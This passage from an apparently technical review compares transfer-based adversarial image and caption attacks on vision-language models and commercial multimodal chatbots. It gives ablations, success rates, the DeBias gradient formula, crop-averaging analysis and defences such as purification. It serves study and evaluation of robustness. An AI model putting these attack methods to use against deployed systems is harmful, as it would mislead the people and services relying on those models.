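Resizing, which comes from attacks on classifiers, added twelve percentage points, while using several captions, the idea specific to matching, added only six. Lu and colleagues did not test five copies of the same size, so some of the gain from resizing may come from averaging over five noisy copies instead of one.

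### How much of the success comes from the text

SGA's main scores come from changing both the image and its captions. Lu and colleagues also tested the image and caption changes separately, again with ALBEF as the surrogate. Sep-Attack uses PGD on the image and BERT-Attack on the text, while Co-Attack coordinates the two.

| Attack | What it changes | TCL | CLIP-ViT | CLIP-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
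| PGD | Image | 3.1% | 9.0% | 10.3% |
| BERT-Attack | Text | 12.6% | 29.3% | 32.7% |
| Sep-Attack | Both | 17.6% | 31.2% | 32.8% |
| Co-Attack | Both | 15.2% | 23.6% | 25.1% |
| SGA | Image | 21.2% | 10.9% | 12.5% |
| SGA | Text | 12.6% | 27.2% | 28.0% |
| SGA | Both | 45.4% | 33.4% | 34.9% |

On TCL, SGA's image perturbations have a larger effect than its changed captions, and combining them has a larger effect than the sum of the two. On CLIP, most of the effect comes from the changed captions. Replacing one word per caption, with no change to the image, gets within about four points of the full SGA on CLIP-ViT and beats Co-Attack. In image retrieval on CLIP-ViT, Sep-Attack scored slightly higher than SGA, with 45.2% against 44.2%.

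The text attack on CLIP probably involves little transfer. BERT-Attack fooled CLIP-ViT 29.3% of the time with ALBEF as the surrogate, 29.7% with TCL, 27.1% with CLIP-CNN and 28.3% with CLIP-ViT itself. Since the choice of surrogate made so little difference, the attack probably works mainly because CLIP is sensitive to damaged captions. The captions changed using ALBEF also fooled CLIP-ViT much more often than they fooled ALBEF itself (11.6%).

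Some of the replacements also remove information, so a person would find the captions harder to match to the images too. In examples from a later attack under the same kind of constraint, the white fence around a dog's garden becomes "a white yellow", and two men stand "on a small" instead of on a rooftop.

The low image-only rates on CLIP may partly reflect the difference in input size. ALBEF takes images of 384 by 384 pixels, and Lu and colleagues shrank the adversarial images to 224 by 224 for CLIP. Shrinking averages neighbouring pixels, which may weaken a fine perturbation. A larger perturbation budget did not help much on CLIP. When Yu and colleagues used ε = 8, PGD's success rate in transferring from ALBEF rose to 24.5% on TCL but was still only 11.0% on CLIP-ViT.

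### Whether transformations from classifier attacks carry over

Lu and colleagues added DIM's random resizing and padding to Co-Attack. The attack's success rate on ALBEF, the surrogate model, fell from 77.2% to 47.0%, but it rose from 15.2% to 22.2% on TCL and from 23.6% to 25.6% on CLIP-ViT. Adding momentum had a similar effect. Adding DIM to Sep-Attack lowered the success rate on ALBEF and all three victim models.

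Liu, Zhou and He (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability in Visual-Language Pre-training Models*, conclude from these results that input transformations designed for classifiers do little to improve transfer between VLP models and considerably weaken the attack on the surrogate. This conclusion is too broad, because they tested only one input transformation, DIM, and not SIM or SIA. DIM still raised Co-Attack's success on TCL by almost half. SGA's resized copies are a transformation of the same general kind, and SGA succeeded 97.2% of the time on its surrogate. A budget of only 2 also gives an attack less room to compensate for a transformation that makes its task harder.

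Later results point clearly the other way. *Towards Highly Transferable Vision-Language Attack via Semantic-Augmented Dynamic Contrastive Interaction* (2026) compares SGA with a version that adds SIA's block transformations:

| Surrogate | Victim | SGA | SGA with SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | TCL | 87.9% | 94.1% |
| ALBEF | CLIP-ViT | 36.7% | 47.5% |
| CLIP-ViT | ALBEF | 22.4% | 44.9% |
| CLIP-ViT | CLIP-CNN | 53.3% | 81.5% |
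| CLIP-CNN | ALBEF | 15.6% | 19.3% |

SIA improved transfer in every pairing of the four models and kept the success rate on the surrogate above 99%. The gain in transfer was large with CLIP-ViT as the surrogate but small with CLIP-CNN. Because SIA transforms only the image, this comparison avoids most of the uncertainty about the text.

SGA's rate on TCL is nearly twice as high here as in its original paper. A larger perturbation budget probably explains the difference, since Yu and colleagues measured almost the same rate, 87.4%, with ε = 8. SIA also slows the attack. On Flickr30K, one version of SGA with SIA took 3.95 hours to produce adversarial examples, compared with 0.83 hours for plain SGA.

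### Shuffling one part of the image

Liu, Zhou and He proposed a milder transformation than the ones they had criticised. Their method, LSSA (local shuffle and sample-based attack), picks a region half as wide and half as high as the image, cuts it into four blocks and shuffles them, leaving the other three quarters of the image unchanged. For a 384-pixel image, the region is 192 pixels wide and each block is 96. At each step, LSSA makes 20 shuffled copies, averages their normalised gradients and updates the image with momentum.

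To test the idea, they added two kinds of shuffling to SGA, with ALBEF as the surrogate. The global version shuffles blocks across the whole image:

| Attack | ALBEF (surrogate) | TCL | CLIP-ViT | CLIP-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGA | 97.2% | 44.7% | 33.3% | 35.4% |
| SGA with global shuffling | 92.0% | 48.3% | 34.9% | 38.9% |
| SGA with local shuffling | 96.5% | 56.2% | 36.0% | 40.4% |

Local and global shuffling both improve transfer, but local shuffling does better on every victim model and loses less attack success on the surrogate. Liu, Zhou and He argue that retrieval depends more on spatial information than classification does. For example, a caption may describe two men on a roof and a third watching them from a ladder. Shuffling the whole image could separate the men from the roof and the ladder, so that the caption no longer fits, while a classifier that only has to find a ladder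 could still be right.

This is plausible, but the experiment does not compare retrieval with classification. ALBEF's image encoder is a vision transformer, and there is evidence from classifiers that transformers handle rearranged patches less well than convolutional networks do. The damage from global shuffling could therefore come from the type of encoder instead of the task. Testing both kinds of shuffling on a classifier with the same encoder would help separate these explanations.

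The text results help explain the smaller gains on CLIP. Local shuffling raised success on CLIP-ViT by less than three points, but changed captions alone already account for most of the successes there, so an improvement that affects only the image has less chance to raise the total success rate.

The full LSSA reached a 59.4% success rate on TCL, about 15 points more than SGA, but most of that increase comes from changes other than shuffling. When Liu, Zhou and He removed only the shuffling, success fell by 4.7 points on TCL, 1.3 on CLIP-ViT and 0.7 on CLIP-CNN. The other differences from SGA include momentum and the treatment of text. LSSA computes the image perturbation against the original captions instead of changed ones. It then chooses replacement words that move the caption away from both the clean image and 20 random variations of the adversarial image.

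### Swapping transformations within one attack

The 2026 paper that added SIA to SGA also introduces a stronger attack, SADCA. Its own image transformation cuts out a random part of the picture, enlarges it and applies further random changes. For text, it joins pairs of captions into longer ones. The paper tests this augmentation by replacing it with DIM, SIA or BSR, the attack that shuffles and rotates four blocks, while keeping the rest of SADCA. The last column is the average over all 12 pairings of a surrogate with a different victim:

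| Transformation | ALBEF to TCL | ALBEF to CLIP-ViT | CLIP-ViT to ALBEF | CLIP-CNN to ALBEF | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIM | 94.7% | 73.4% | 50.0% | 23.8% | 65.4% |
| SIA | 99.6% | 70.6% | 77.7% | 42.5% | 76.3% |
| BSR | 98.7% | 77.3% | 79.4% | 37.0% | 77.4% |
| SADCA's own | 98.5% | 81.1% | 87.1% | 49.4% | 82.0% |

SADCA's own augmentation has the highest average and the best result in nine of the 12 pairings. Part of its lead may come from the joined captions, which the three replacements presumably lack. An enlarged crop also resembles the resizing that worked well for S4ST in targeted attacks on classifiers.

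Whether DIM or SIA works better depends heavily on the surrogate, and a ranking from attacks on classifiers would not have shown this. DIM beats SIA in all four pairings with ALBEF or TCL as the surrogate and one of the two CLIP models as the victim. With CLIP-ViT as the surrogate and ALBEF as the victim, SIA leads by almost 28 points.

BSR's results do not fit well with the argument about layout. BSR moves every block of the picture, yet its average is slightly higher than that of SIA, which keeps the blocks in place. It also did not weaken the attack on the surrogate, which succeeded 100% of the time with all four transformations. BSR matched or beat SIA in eight of the nine pairings where the surrogate's image encoder was a transformer, and did worse in all three where it was a ResNet. If transformers were the encoders that needed an intact layout, the opposite pattern would be expected.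 However, BSR's blocks are larger than LSSA's and preserve more of each object.

### Correcting for the surrogate's own tendencies

Liu, Ouyang and Cui's GLEAM (2025) combines transformations of the whole image with transformations of parts of it. In Yu and colleagues' tests with ε = 8, it did much better than SGA, especially between different kinds of model. Its success rate was 66.9% from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT, compared with 37.1% for SGA, and 51.8% from CLIP-ViT to ALBEF, compared with 22.8%. Between the closely related ALBEF and TCL, GLEAM reached 96.3% and SGA 87.4%. These scores also reflect changes to the captions, so they do not isolate the effect of the image transformations.

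Averaging over transformed copies can't remove the error they share, so Yu and colleagues' own method, DeBias-Attack, tries to estimate part of that error and subtract it.

The idea came from an experiment in which Yu and colleagues used CLIP-ViT as the surrogate and computed perturbations on real photographs, on random noise and on the average of all images in the dataset, which is little more than a blur. They then added each perturbation to a real photograph. The perturbations from noise and from the average image lost more of their strength on ALBEF and TCL than those from photographs, but transferred better to the related CLIP-CNN. Since noise and the average image show almost nothing, Yu and colleagues attribute their perturbations mainly to the surrogate's own tendencies, which they call surrogate-specific bias.

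DeBias-Attack therefore computes two auxiliary perturbations, one on the real photograph and one on the average image with a little fresh noise at each step. It adds each to the real photograph and calculates the surrogate's gradient there. Call the first gradient $g_m$ (main) and the second $g_r$ (reference). The attack then removes most of the part of $g_m$ that points in the same direction as $g_r$:

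$$c = \frac{\max(g_m \cdot g_r, \, 0)}{\lVert g_r \rVert^2}, \qquad d = g_m - \beta \, c \, g_r$$

The correction strength β is 0.9. Suppose that, for two pixel values, $g_m$ is (4, 3) and $g_r$ is (2, 0). Then $c = 8/4 = 2$, and $d$ is (0.4, 3). The attack adds $d$ to the gradient at the current adversarial image and uses the signs of the sum for its update. If that gradient is (−1, 2), the sum is (−0.6, 5), so the attack lowers the first value and raises the second. Without the correction, the sum would be (3, 5), and the attack would raise both values.

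Yu and colleagues varied β with ALBEF as the surrogate:

| β | TCL | CLIP-ViT | CLIP-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | 93.3% | 56.9% | 59.3% |
| 0.5 | 92.3% | 61.1% | 64.6% |
| 0.8 | 91.3% | 66.5% | 67.1% |
| 0.9 | 91.9% | 70.1% | 70.9% |
| 1.0 | 89.5% | 63.9% | 66.9% |
| 1.5 | 88.7% | 61.6% | 64.5% |

The correction improves results on CLIP at every strength in the table, by up to 13 points, and slightly worsens them on TCL. The sharp drop between 0.9 and 1.0 is suspicious because the two settings remove nearly the same amount. Some of the peak at 0.9 may be chance, so a gain of five to ten points is a safer estimate.

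Yu and colleagues also derive a condition for the correction to help. Let $g_v$ be the victim's gradient and α the step size. Ignoring curvature and the sign function, the correction changes the victim's loss after one step by an extra

$$-\alpha \, \beta \, c \; (g_v \cdot g_r)$$

This is positive only if $g_v$ and $g_r$ point in partly opposite directions. A tendency found only in the surrogate would be unrelated to the victim's gradient, so the product would be zero and removing the tendency would make no difference. The sign function may explain why the correction can help even then. It moves every pixel value by the same amount, so a large but useless component can decide the direction of many of them, as it would have for the first value in the example. The formula may also explain the small loss on TCL. TCL is so similar to ALBEF that the reference gradient probably raises its loss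 too, so subtracting that gradient removes something useful.

In the main results, DeBias-Attack beats GLEAM on CLIP-ViT by 70.1% to 66.9%, and by a wider margin when transferring from CLIP-ViT to ALBEF, 61.5% to 51.8%. Its score on TCL is uncertain because the main comparison gives 97.7%, but the tests of β give 91.9% for what should be the same attack. The lower figure would put it behind GLEAM.

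Image captioning tests the effect of the adversarial image alone, because the model receives no text. Lu and colleagues computed adversarial images on ALBEF and gave them to BLIP, a VLP model that writes captions. CIDEr, a score for agreement with human captions, fell from 133.3 to 116.0 with SGA, and Liu, Zhou and He lowered it to 108.7 with LSSA. With a larger perturbation budget of 8, Yu and colleagues report 91.2 for SGA, 59.7 for GLEAM and 56.3 for DeBias-Attack. Image perturbations computed for retrieval can therefore damage generated captions considerably, although a lower CIDEr score does not distinguish wrong captions from those that are only worded differently.

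## Transfer to multimodal large language models

Researchers can't calculate gradients through a commercial MLLM, so they compute adversarial images on open vision encoders, usually CLIP's. They then give the MLLM each image and ask what it shows. All the studies below use still images. Separate research uses images to bypass a model's safeguards, but those images have often failed to transfer between models.

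Most of the attacks on image descriptions are targeted. The attacker starts with one photograph, such as a dog in a garden, and picks a second, such as a child eating cake, that the MLLM should describe instead. The attack then moves the first image's vectors towards those of the second:

$$\max_{\delta} \; \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \cos\big(f_m(T_s(x + \delta)),\; f_m(T_t(x_{tar}))\big)$$

Here $f_m$ is one of $M$ surrogate encoders, $x$ is the first photograph, and $x_{tar}$ is the second. The transformation $T_s$ applies to the source and $T_t$ to the target, and either can leave its image unchanged. An untargeted attack pushes the vectors away from those of the clean photograph in no particular direction.

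Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Grounding-Driven Attack* that such an image transfers only if the perturbation changes the output of the victim's encoder and this change then passes through the connecting module and the language model to alter the answer. Most earlier studies of encoder attacks assumed that the victim used the surrogate's encoder or a very similar one, which made it easy to change the encoder's output.

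### Scoring free-text answers

Unlike a classifier's label, a description of an image can be partly right. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, scored their attack, M-Attack, in two ways. In the first, the victim model describes both the adversarial image and the target image, and another language model rates how similar the two descriptions are. The attack counts as a success if the rating is above 0.3 out of 1. In the second, people label each target image with a few keywords, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake", and a language model checks how many of them match the description of the adversarial image.

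M-Attack's success rate on GPT-4o, measured on 100 images, depended heavily on the rule:

| Rule for success | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating above 0.3 | 95% |
| At least one keyword matches | 82% |
| More than half of the keywords match | 54% |
| All keywords match | 13% |

At least 13 of the judge's 95 successes were therefore descriptions that matched no keyword. The loosest keyword rule can also overcount successes. In a later test of an older attack on GPT-6 Astra, the descriptions of 13% to 14% of images matched at least one keyword, but the judge counted 2% or fewer as successes. Everyday words probably match by accident.

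Other studies set a stricter threshold. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires a rating above 0.5. If a judge rates five descriptions at 0.2, 0.35, 0.4, 0.45 and 0.6, the success rate is 80% with the lower threshold and 20% with the higher one. M-Attack's average rating on GPT-5.4 was 0.325, above the lower threshold, but only 29.1% of its images passed the higher one.

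Answers to specific questions are easier to score. Nie and colleagues asked six commercial models questions about photographs and found an average accuracy of 60.7% without an attack. M-Attack reduced this by about half, to 29.3%, and their own newer attack reduced it by about three quarters, to 16.1%.

Targeted scores also understate the damage. Li and colleagues examined the failures of three earlier attacks and found that 6% to 76% of the descriptions were vague, depending on the attack and the model, and used words such as "blurry" or "abstract". These descriptions did not mention the target, but they no longer described the original photograph clearly either.

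### Frequency changes in the attack on Bard

In 2023, Dong, Chen and colleagues tested Google's chatbot Bard in *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?* Their attack, SSA-CWA, combines SSA's random frequency changes with several surrogates and a search for flat regions of the surrogates' losses. Li and colleagues give its success rate on Bard as 22%, with another 5% of images rejected. That rate is for the combined attack, so it doesn't measure how much the frequency changes contributed.

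SSA-CWA has done poorly in later comparisons. With a budget of 16 and the 0.3 threshold, it succeeded 9% of the time on GPT-4o, 4% on Gemini 2.0 and 5% on Claude 3.5. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on newer models and reported 11% on GPT-6 Astra, 17% on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 26% on Grok 4.7. The newer models were no harder to fool with this attack, though a different judge scored those results.

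M-Attack did far better on all of these models, and it used less computation and altered the images less visibly than SSA-CWA. SSA-CWA took 546 seconds per image on one graphics card, while M-Attack took 22. On average, SSA-CWA changed each pixel value by about 15 of the 16 units allowed, and M-Attack by about 8. When people in a small study were asked to pick the more heavily altered half of a set of images from four attacks, they picked 54% of SSA-CWA's images and 30% of M-Attack's.

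### Random crops in M-Attack

M-Attack uses a much simpler transformation. At each step, it takes a large random crop of the image, enlarges it to full size and compares its vectors with those of a random crop of the target. The gradient passes back through the enlargement only to the pixels inside the image's crop. S4ST also crops and enlarges the image about half the time.

The surrogates are three CLIP encoders that differ in patch size and training data. With a perturbation budget of 16, M-Attack succeeded on 95% of images against GPT-4o, 78% against Gemini 2.0 and 29% against Claude 3.5, by the judge's rating.

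Li and colleagues then removed parts of the attack to see what each contributed. Using one surrogate instead of three lowered the success rates by about 40%. Without cropping the source image, most attacks failed, even with the same surrogates and loss. Cropping the target made little difference. The team also found that combining source cropping with the additional surrogates helped more than the sum of their separate gains.

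The uncropped version also overfitted to the surrogate models, as attacks on classifiers can. It brought the adversarial image's vectors closest to the target's on the surrogates but had the lowest success rate on the victim models.

The team also tried replacing cropping with other transformations. Rotation and shifting, which also push part of the picture out of the frame, worked fairly well, but random colour changes did not. Such colour changes usually include brightness, so this is the study's closest test of SIM's dimming, though an imperfect one because SIM averages over five fixed intensities. The result is consistent with SIM's poor performance in the targeted tests of S4ST.

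Li and colleagues believe that cropping works because it forces each region of the image to carry recognisable details of the target. They found that perturbations from failed attacks were spread almost evenly over their allowed range and had little visible structure. But cropping also changes the surrogates' input at every step, which could reduce overfitting whether or not the details are recognisable. Their experiments don't separate these two explanations.

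### Overlapping crops with almost unrelated gradients

Xiaohan Zhao and colleagues found that two crops of an image can yield very different gradients for the pixels they share, even when they share most of their pixels. They kept the target fixed, drew pairs of random crops and compared the gradients in the area that both crops covered. The cosine similarity fell below 0.1 as soon as the shared area was less than 80% of the two crops' combined area. In M-Attack, where the target crop also changes, the gradients of consecutive steps were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity close to zero.

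They attribute this partly to the fixed grid of patches in vision transformers. If the patches are 16 pixels wide and the image shifts four pixels sideways, each patch loses a quarter of its columns and gains as many from its neighbour. These small changes spread through the whole network.

A transformer's gradient is also concentrated in sharp spikes. If a row of four pixels has the gradient (0, 9, 0, 1), shifting the pattern one pixel to the left gives (9, 0, 1, 0). The two have the same shape but a cosine similarity of zero. The gradients of a ResNet-50 stayed much more consistent across heavily overlapping crops, which supports the idea that the architecture is responsible.

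These results cast doubt on TIM's assumption that the gradient stays in place when the image moves slightly. They don't test TIM directly, because crops also enlarge the image, but a transformer surrogate seems unlikely to satisfy the assumption.

The second cause is the mismatch between the two crops. Cropping the source determines which part of the image gets the update, while cropping the target changes the vector that the attack aims for. If one target crop contains the child and the next contains mostly the table, successive steps move the image towards different vectors.

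The improved attack, M-Attack-V2, deals with both problems. It averages the gradients from ten source crops per step, transforms the target only mildly, and adds two similar photographs as extra targets. It also uses momentum and a slightly different set of four CLIP encoders.

### How averaging crops compares with SIA

SIA averages 20 copies per step for much the same reason. Xiaohan Zhao and colleagues write the gradient from crop $k$ as

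$$g_k = \mu + \xi_k$$

where $\mu$ is the average over all possible crops and $\xi_k$ is whatever is peculiar to this one. If $\xi_k$ has variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $K$ independent crops has variance $\sigma^2 / K$. Their published bound has a further term for crops whose peculiarities are correlated, but for independent crops of the same image this term should be zero, because $\mu$ already contains everything the crops have in common.

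The paper's measurements allow a rough estimate of how noisy these gradients are. Two separate averages of $K$ crops have an expected similarity of about

$$\frac{\lVert \mu \rVert^2}{\lVert \mu \rVert^2 + \sigma^2 / K}$$

With ten crops, M-Attack-V2 had a similarity of around 0.2 between steps. If the image and the target hardly change between steps, this implies that $\sigma^2$ is about 40 times $\lVert \mu \rVert^2$. The formula then gives a similarity of 1/41, or 0.024, for single crops, which fits the near-zero value in M-Attack. On the same estimate, the gradient from one crop has a cosine of only 0.16 with the shared direction $\mu$, rising to 0.45 for ten crops, 0.58 for 20 and 0.85 for 100.

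Averaging more copies should therefore keep helping beyond the point where it stops in SIA, whose success levelled off at about 20 copies. M-Attack-V2 provides some evidence of this, as its success on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol rose from 62% and 60% with five crops to 70% with 40. But the SIA test used ResNet-18, a convolutional surrogate whose gradients are probably steadier even before averaging. SIA's copies also contain the whole image, while a crop leaves some pixels without any gradient, so averaging several crops fills in these gaps as well as reducing noise.

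As with SIA, using more copies can't cancel errors that come from the surrogates, but adding a different kind of surrogate can help. Adding two encoders from outside the CLIP family raised M-Attack-V2's success on three GPT-6 models by 7 to 14 percentage points.

To measure what averaging contributes, the researchers removed it while keeping the same surrogates:

| Version | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Astra |
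|---|---|---|
| Full M-Attack-V2 | 58% | 68% |
| One crop per step | 44% | 57% |
| One crop per step, no extra targets | 32% | 49% |
| No momentum | 46% | 70% |

Averaging over crops adds 14 points on one model and 11 on the other. These gains are uncertain because each rate comes from only 100 images and the attack's score varies a lot between tests. In the main comparison, which appears to use the same settings, M-Attack-V2 reached 76% on GPT-6 Luna, 18 points higher than in this table, and 60% on GPT-6 Astra, eight points lower.

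A larger test on 1,000 image pairs gives more reliable results for the attack as a whole, but it does not isolate the effect of the averaging. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 53% of the pairs against GPT-6 Astra and 61% against GPT-6 Luna, compared with 28% and 32% for M-Attack.

Some of the improvement comes from extra computation. M-Attack-V2 did better after 100 steps than M-Attack did after 500, but it used ten crops per step, so it had processed 1,000 crops, twice as many as M-Attack. Nie and colleagues timed the ten-crop version at 283 seconds per image. A two-crop version took 24 seconds, barely longer than M-Attack, and still raised success by 13 points on Claude 3.7 and six on GPT-4o.

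### Newer models are not always harder to fool

The two attacks have now faced several generations of commercial models. All the rates in this table use a budget of 16 and the 0.3 threshold:

| Victim | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 99% |
| Claude 3.7, with extended thinking | 35% | 67% |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 98% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% |
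| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% |
| Grok 4.7 | 95% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 95% |

OpenAI's models became much more resistant between GPT-5 and GPT-6, while Anthropic's became less resistant between Claude 3.7 and Sonnet 5.5. GPT-4o judged the first three rows and GPT-6.1 Sol the rest, but a change of judge can't easily explain why the two developers' results moved in opposite directions. One possible reason is that a developer's new encoder resembles CLIP more or less closely than its old one did.

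A smaller perturbation budget widens the relative differences in success rate between victim models. At a budget of 8, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 98% of images against Grok 4.7 and 44% against GPT-6 Astra. At a budget of 4, the rates were 57% and 13%.

### Changing the surrogate as well as the image

In September 2026, Nie and colleagues presented O-Attack, which also averages over random crops but gets more of its variety from the surrogates. It uses several late layers of an encoder, whereas earlier attacks compare only the vectors from the last layer. They argue that these late layers also match images with texts and sometimes resemble a victim's layers more closely than the last one. O-Attack also pulls the image towards descriptions of the target and away from descriptions of the original.

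At each step, O-Attack applies dropout, randomly switching off a small share of the connections inside the surrogates. This is more literally model augmentation than SIM is, because it alters the network instead of its input. The loss also penalises perturbations that work much better on some crops and surrogates than on others.

The evaluation used 1,000 pairs of images, a budget of 16 and the stricter threshold of 0.5. Across ten commercial MLLMs, the average success rate was 77.1% for O-Attack, 65.5% for M-Attack-V2 and 36.2% for M-Attack. O-Attack and M-Attack use the same three CLIP encoders, so the gap between them can't be due to additional surrogates. On 14 other models, O-Attack's success rate ranged from 49.2% on Seed 2.0 to 95.5% on LLaVA 1.6, an open model.

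Their ablations cover six of the commercial models:

| Version of the attack | Average success |
|---|---|
| Full O-Attack, ten crops | 81.4% |
| Eight crops | 77.3% |
| Five crops | 75.2% |
| Three crops | 71.7% |
| No dropout | 71.2% |
| No text descriptions | 64.2% |
| No dropout, late layers or text | 59.8% |
| M-Attack | 39.7% |

The stripped-down version in the second-to-last row still beats M-Attack by 20 points with the same surrogates. Averaging over several crops probably explains a good part of this gap, but the version also keeps the penalty for uneven results and an update rule different from M-Attack's.

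Dropout appears to add ten points, but most of that gain depends on the one schedule that worked best on these victim models, since three other schedules reached only 72.7% to 75.8%. Unlike the full attack, the reduced versions have whole-number rates on each model, which suggests that the team tested them on fewer images.

More reasoning did not make the models more resistant to these attacks. O-Attack succeeded on GPT-5.5 64% of the time without reasoning and 70% with high reasoning effort. M-Attack had fooled OpenAI's reasoning model o1 94% of the time, almost the same as its rate on GPT-4o. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because the reasoning happens in text, while paired models such as o1 and GPT-4o share similar vision components. If the encoder represents a dog as a child with a cake, the language model's reasoning starts from that error.

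### The closest tests of block transformations

The comparisons behind M-Attack, M-Attack-V2 and O-Attack do not include SIM, SIA or BSR. It is therefore unclear whether the large gains that SIA and BSR bring on classifiers and image-text matching models would carry over to these MLLMs. The nearest evidence comes from LSSA, which shuffles the blocks in one part of the image. Liu, Zhou and He computed LSSA examples on ALBEF and tried them on four open MLLMs, asking each model whether the picture matched a caption:

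| Attack | BLIP-2 | VisualGLM | MiniGPT-4 | PandaGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Co-Attack | 19.8% | 10.4% | 25.8% | 19.1% |
| SGA | 20.5% | 10.7% | 25.5% | 19.5% |
| LSSA | 21.6% | 11.5% | 27.6% | 20.7% |

Transformations give almost no benefit when the victim is one of these MLLMs. LSSA comes first on every model, but only by 0.8 to 2.0 points over SGA. Even Co-Attack, which does not transform the image, is within two points. By contrast, on TCL, a model closely related to ALBEF, SGA's success rate was nearly three times Co-Attack's, and LSSA's was nearly four times.

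The perturbation budget may partly explain this. It was 2 in LSSA's retrieval tests, an eighth of M-Attack's. ALBEF is also the only surrogate, and M-Attack was much weaker with a single encoder. The scoring may also hide some differences. When the caption belongs to the photograph, the right answer is always "yes", so a model that tends to agree with its user will look robust even if it has misread the picture. All three attacks also alter captions, so if the questions used the altered versions, some of the successes could come from the text.

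### Encoders and chatbots rely on different regions

Zhang and colleagues offer an explanation for weak transfer that concerns where a perturbation falls. For each image, they marked the 20% of patches that mattered most to a model and compared these patches across models. They measured the overlap as the number of patches in both sets divided by the number in either. For two sets chosen at random, the expected overlap is about

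$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.2}{0.2 + 0.2 - 0.2 \times 0.2} \approx 0.11$$

A large CLIP encoder and LLaVA 1.5 had an overlap of 0.112, no better than chance, even though LLaVA 1.5 contains a large CLIP encoder. This suggests that the patches that stand out to an encoder are not necessarily the ones the language model uses when it writes its answer. A perturbation concentrated on the patches that stand out to the encoder might reach the victim model's encoder intact and still leave the description unchanged.

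Using a caption to find the relevant patches in CLIP doubled the overlap with LLaVA to 0.223. Hiding these patches also removed more of the important words from a model's description than hiding the same number at random. In VT-Attack, an earlier encoder attack, the strongest perturbations had an overlap of only 0.130 with the caption-related patches, and the attack touched just 41% of the most relevant ones. In one example, much of the perturbation fell on the background instead of a person's face.

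GDA concentrates the perturbation on the regions that the caption mentions, and the GDA paper reports better transfer to open and commercial models than with earlier encoder attacks. However, GDA treats ε as an average over the image instead of a limit for each pixel value. Suppose ε is 16, and the attack spreads half of the total evenly and puts the other half into an object that fills a quarter of the image. The limit is then 8 outside the object and 40 inside it. This gives GDA an advantage over attacks that must keep every change within 16, so comparing them at the same nominal ε would be unfair.

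Cropping may have a milder version of the same effect. Large random crops nearly always include the centre of the image, where photographers tend to put the main subject, so M-Attack updates those pixels more often than the ones at the edges. Li and colleagues found that the perturbation built up in the centre. None of the ablations tests whether this concentration matters more than the variety of the crops.

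### Compression, purification and detection

Xiaohan Zhao and colleagues applied two defences to finished adversarial images before showing them to the MLLMs: JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, and DiffPure, the diffusion purification also tested on classifiers. These are M-Attack-V2's success rates:

| Defence | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 67% | 97% |
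| JPEG compression | 97% | 68% | 82% |
| Light purification | 72% | 20% | 56% |
| Strong purification | 7% | 6% | 8% |

JPEG compression hardly helps as a defense. Light purification reduces M-Attack's success rate to 43% on GPT-4o and 32% on Gemini 2.5, but it is much less effective against M-Attack-V2. One reason may be that successful M-Attack-V2 perturbations contain visible outlines of the target, and purification tends to leave broad patterns in place, as Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found with classifiers in 2023.

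Strong purification stops the attack almost completely. The paper describes M-Attack-V2 as still the most effective attack, but AnyAttack, one of the weaker methods, scores 6%, 3% and 7%, so the remaining differences mean little. The drawback is that purification this strong comes close to generating a new image. The tests do not include clean photographs, so they don't show how much purification would degrade a provider's service in ordinary use. They also don't cover attacks that account for purification when computing the perturbation.

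Participants who sorted 50 images, half of them altered by M-Attack-V2 with a budget of 16, identified 42% of the altered images and wrongly suspected 2% of the clean ones. With a budget of 8, they identified 27% of the altered images. M-Attack-V2 had a 98% success rate on OpenAI's o3, which can zoom in on parts of an image as it reasons, although o3 sometimes flagged something as wrong. In one case, it marked the centre of the picture as uncertain and inspected it more closely, but its final answer still described something close to the target.
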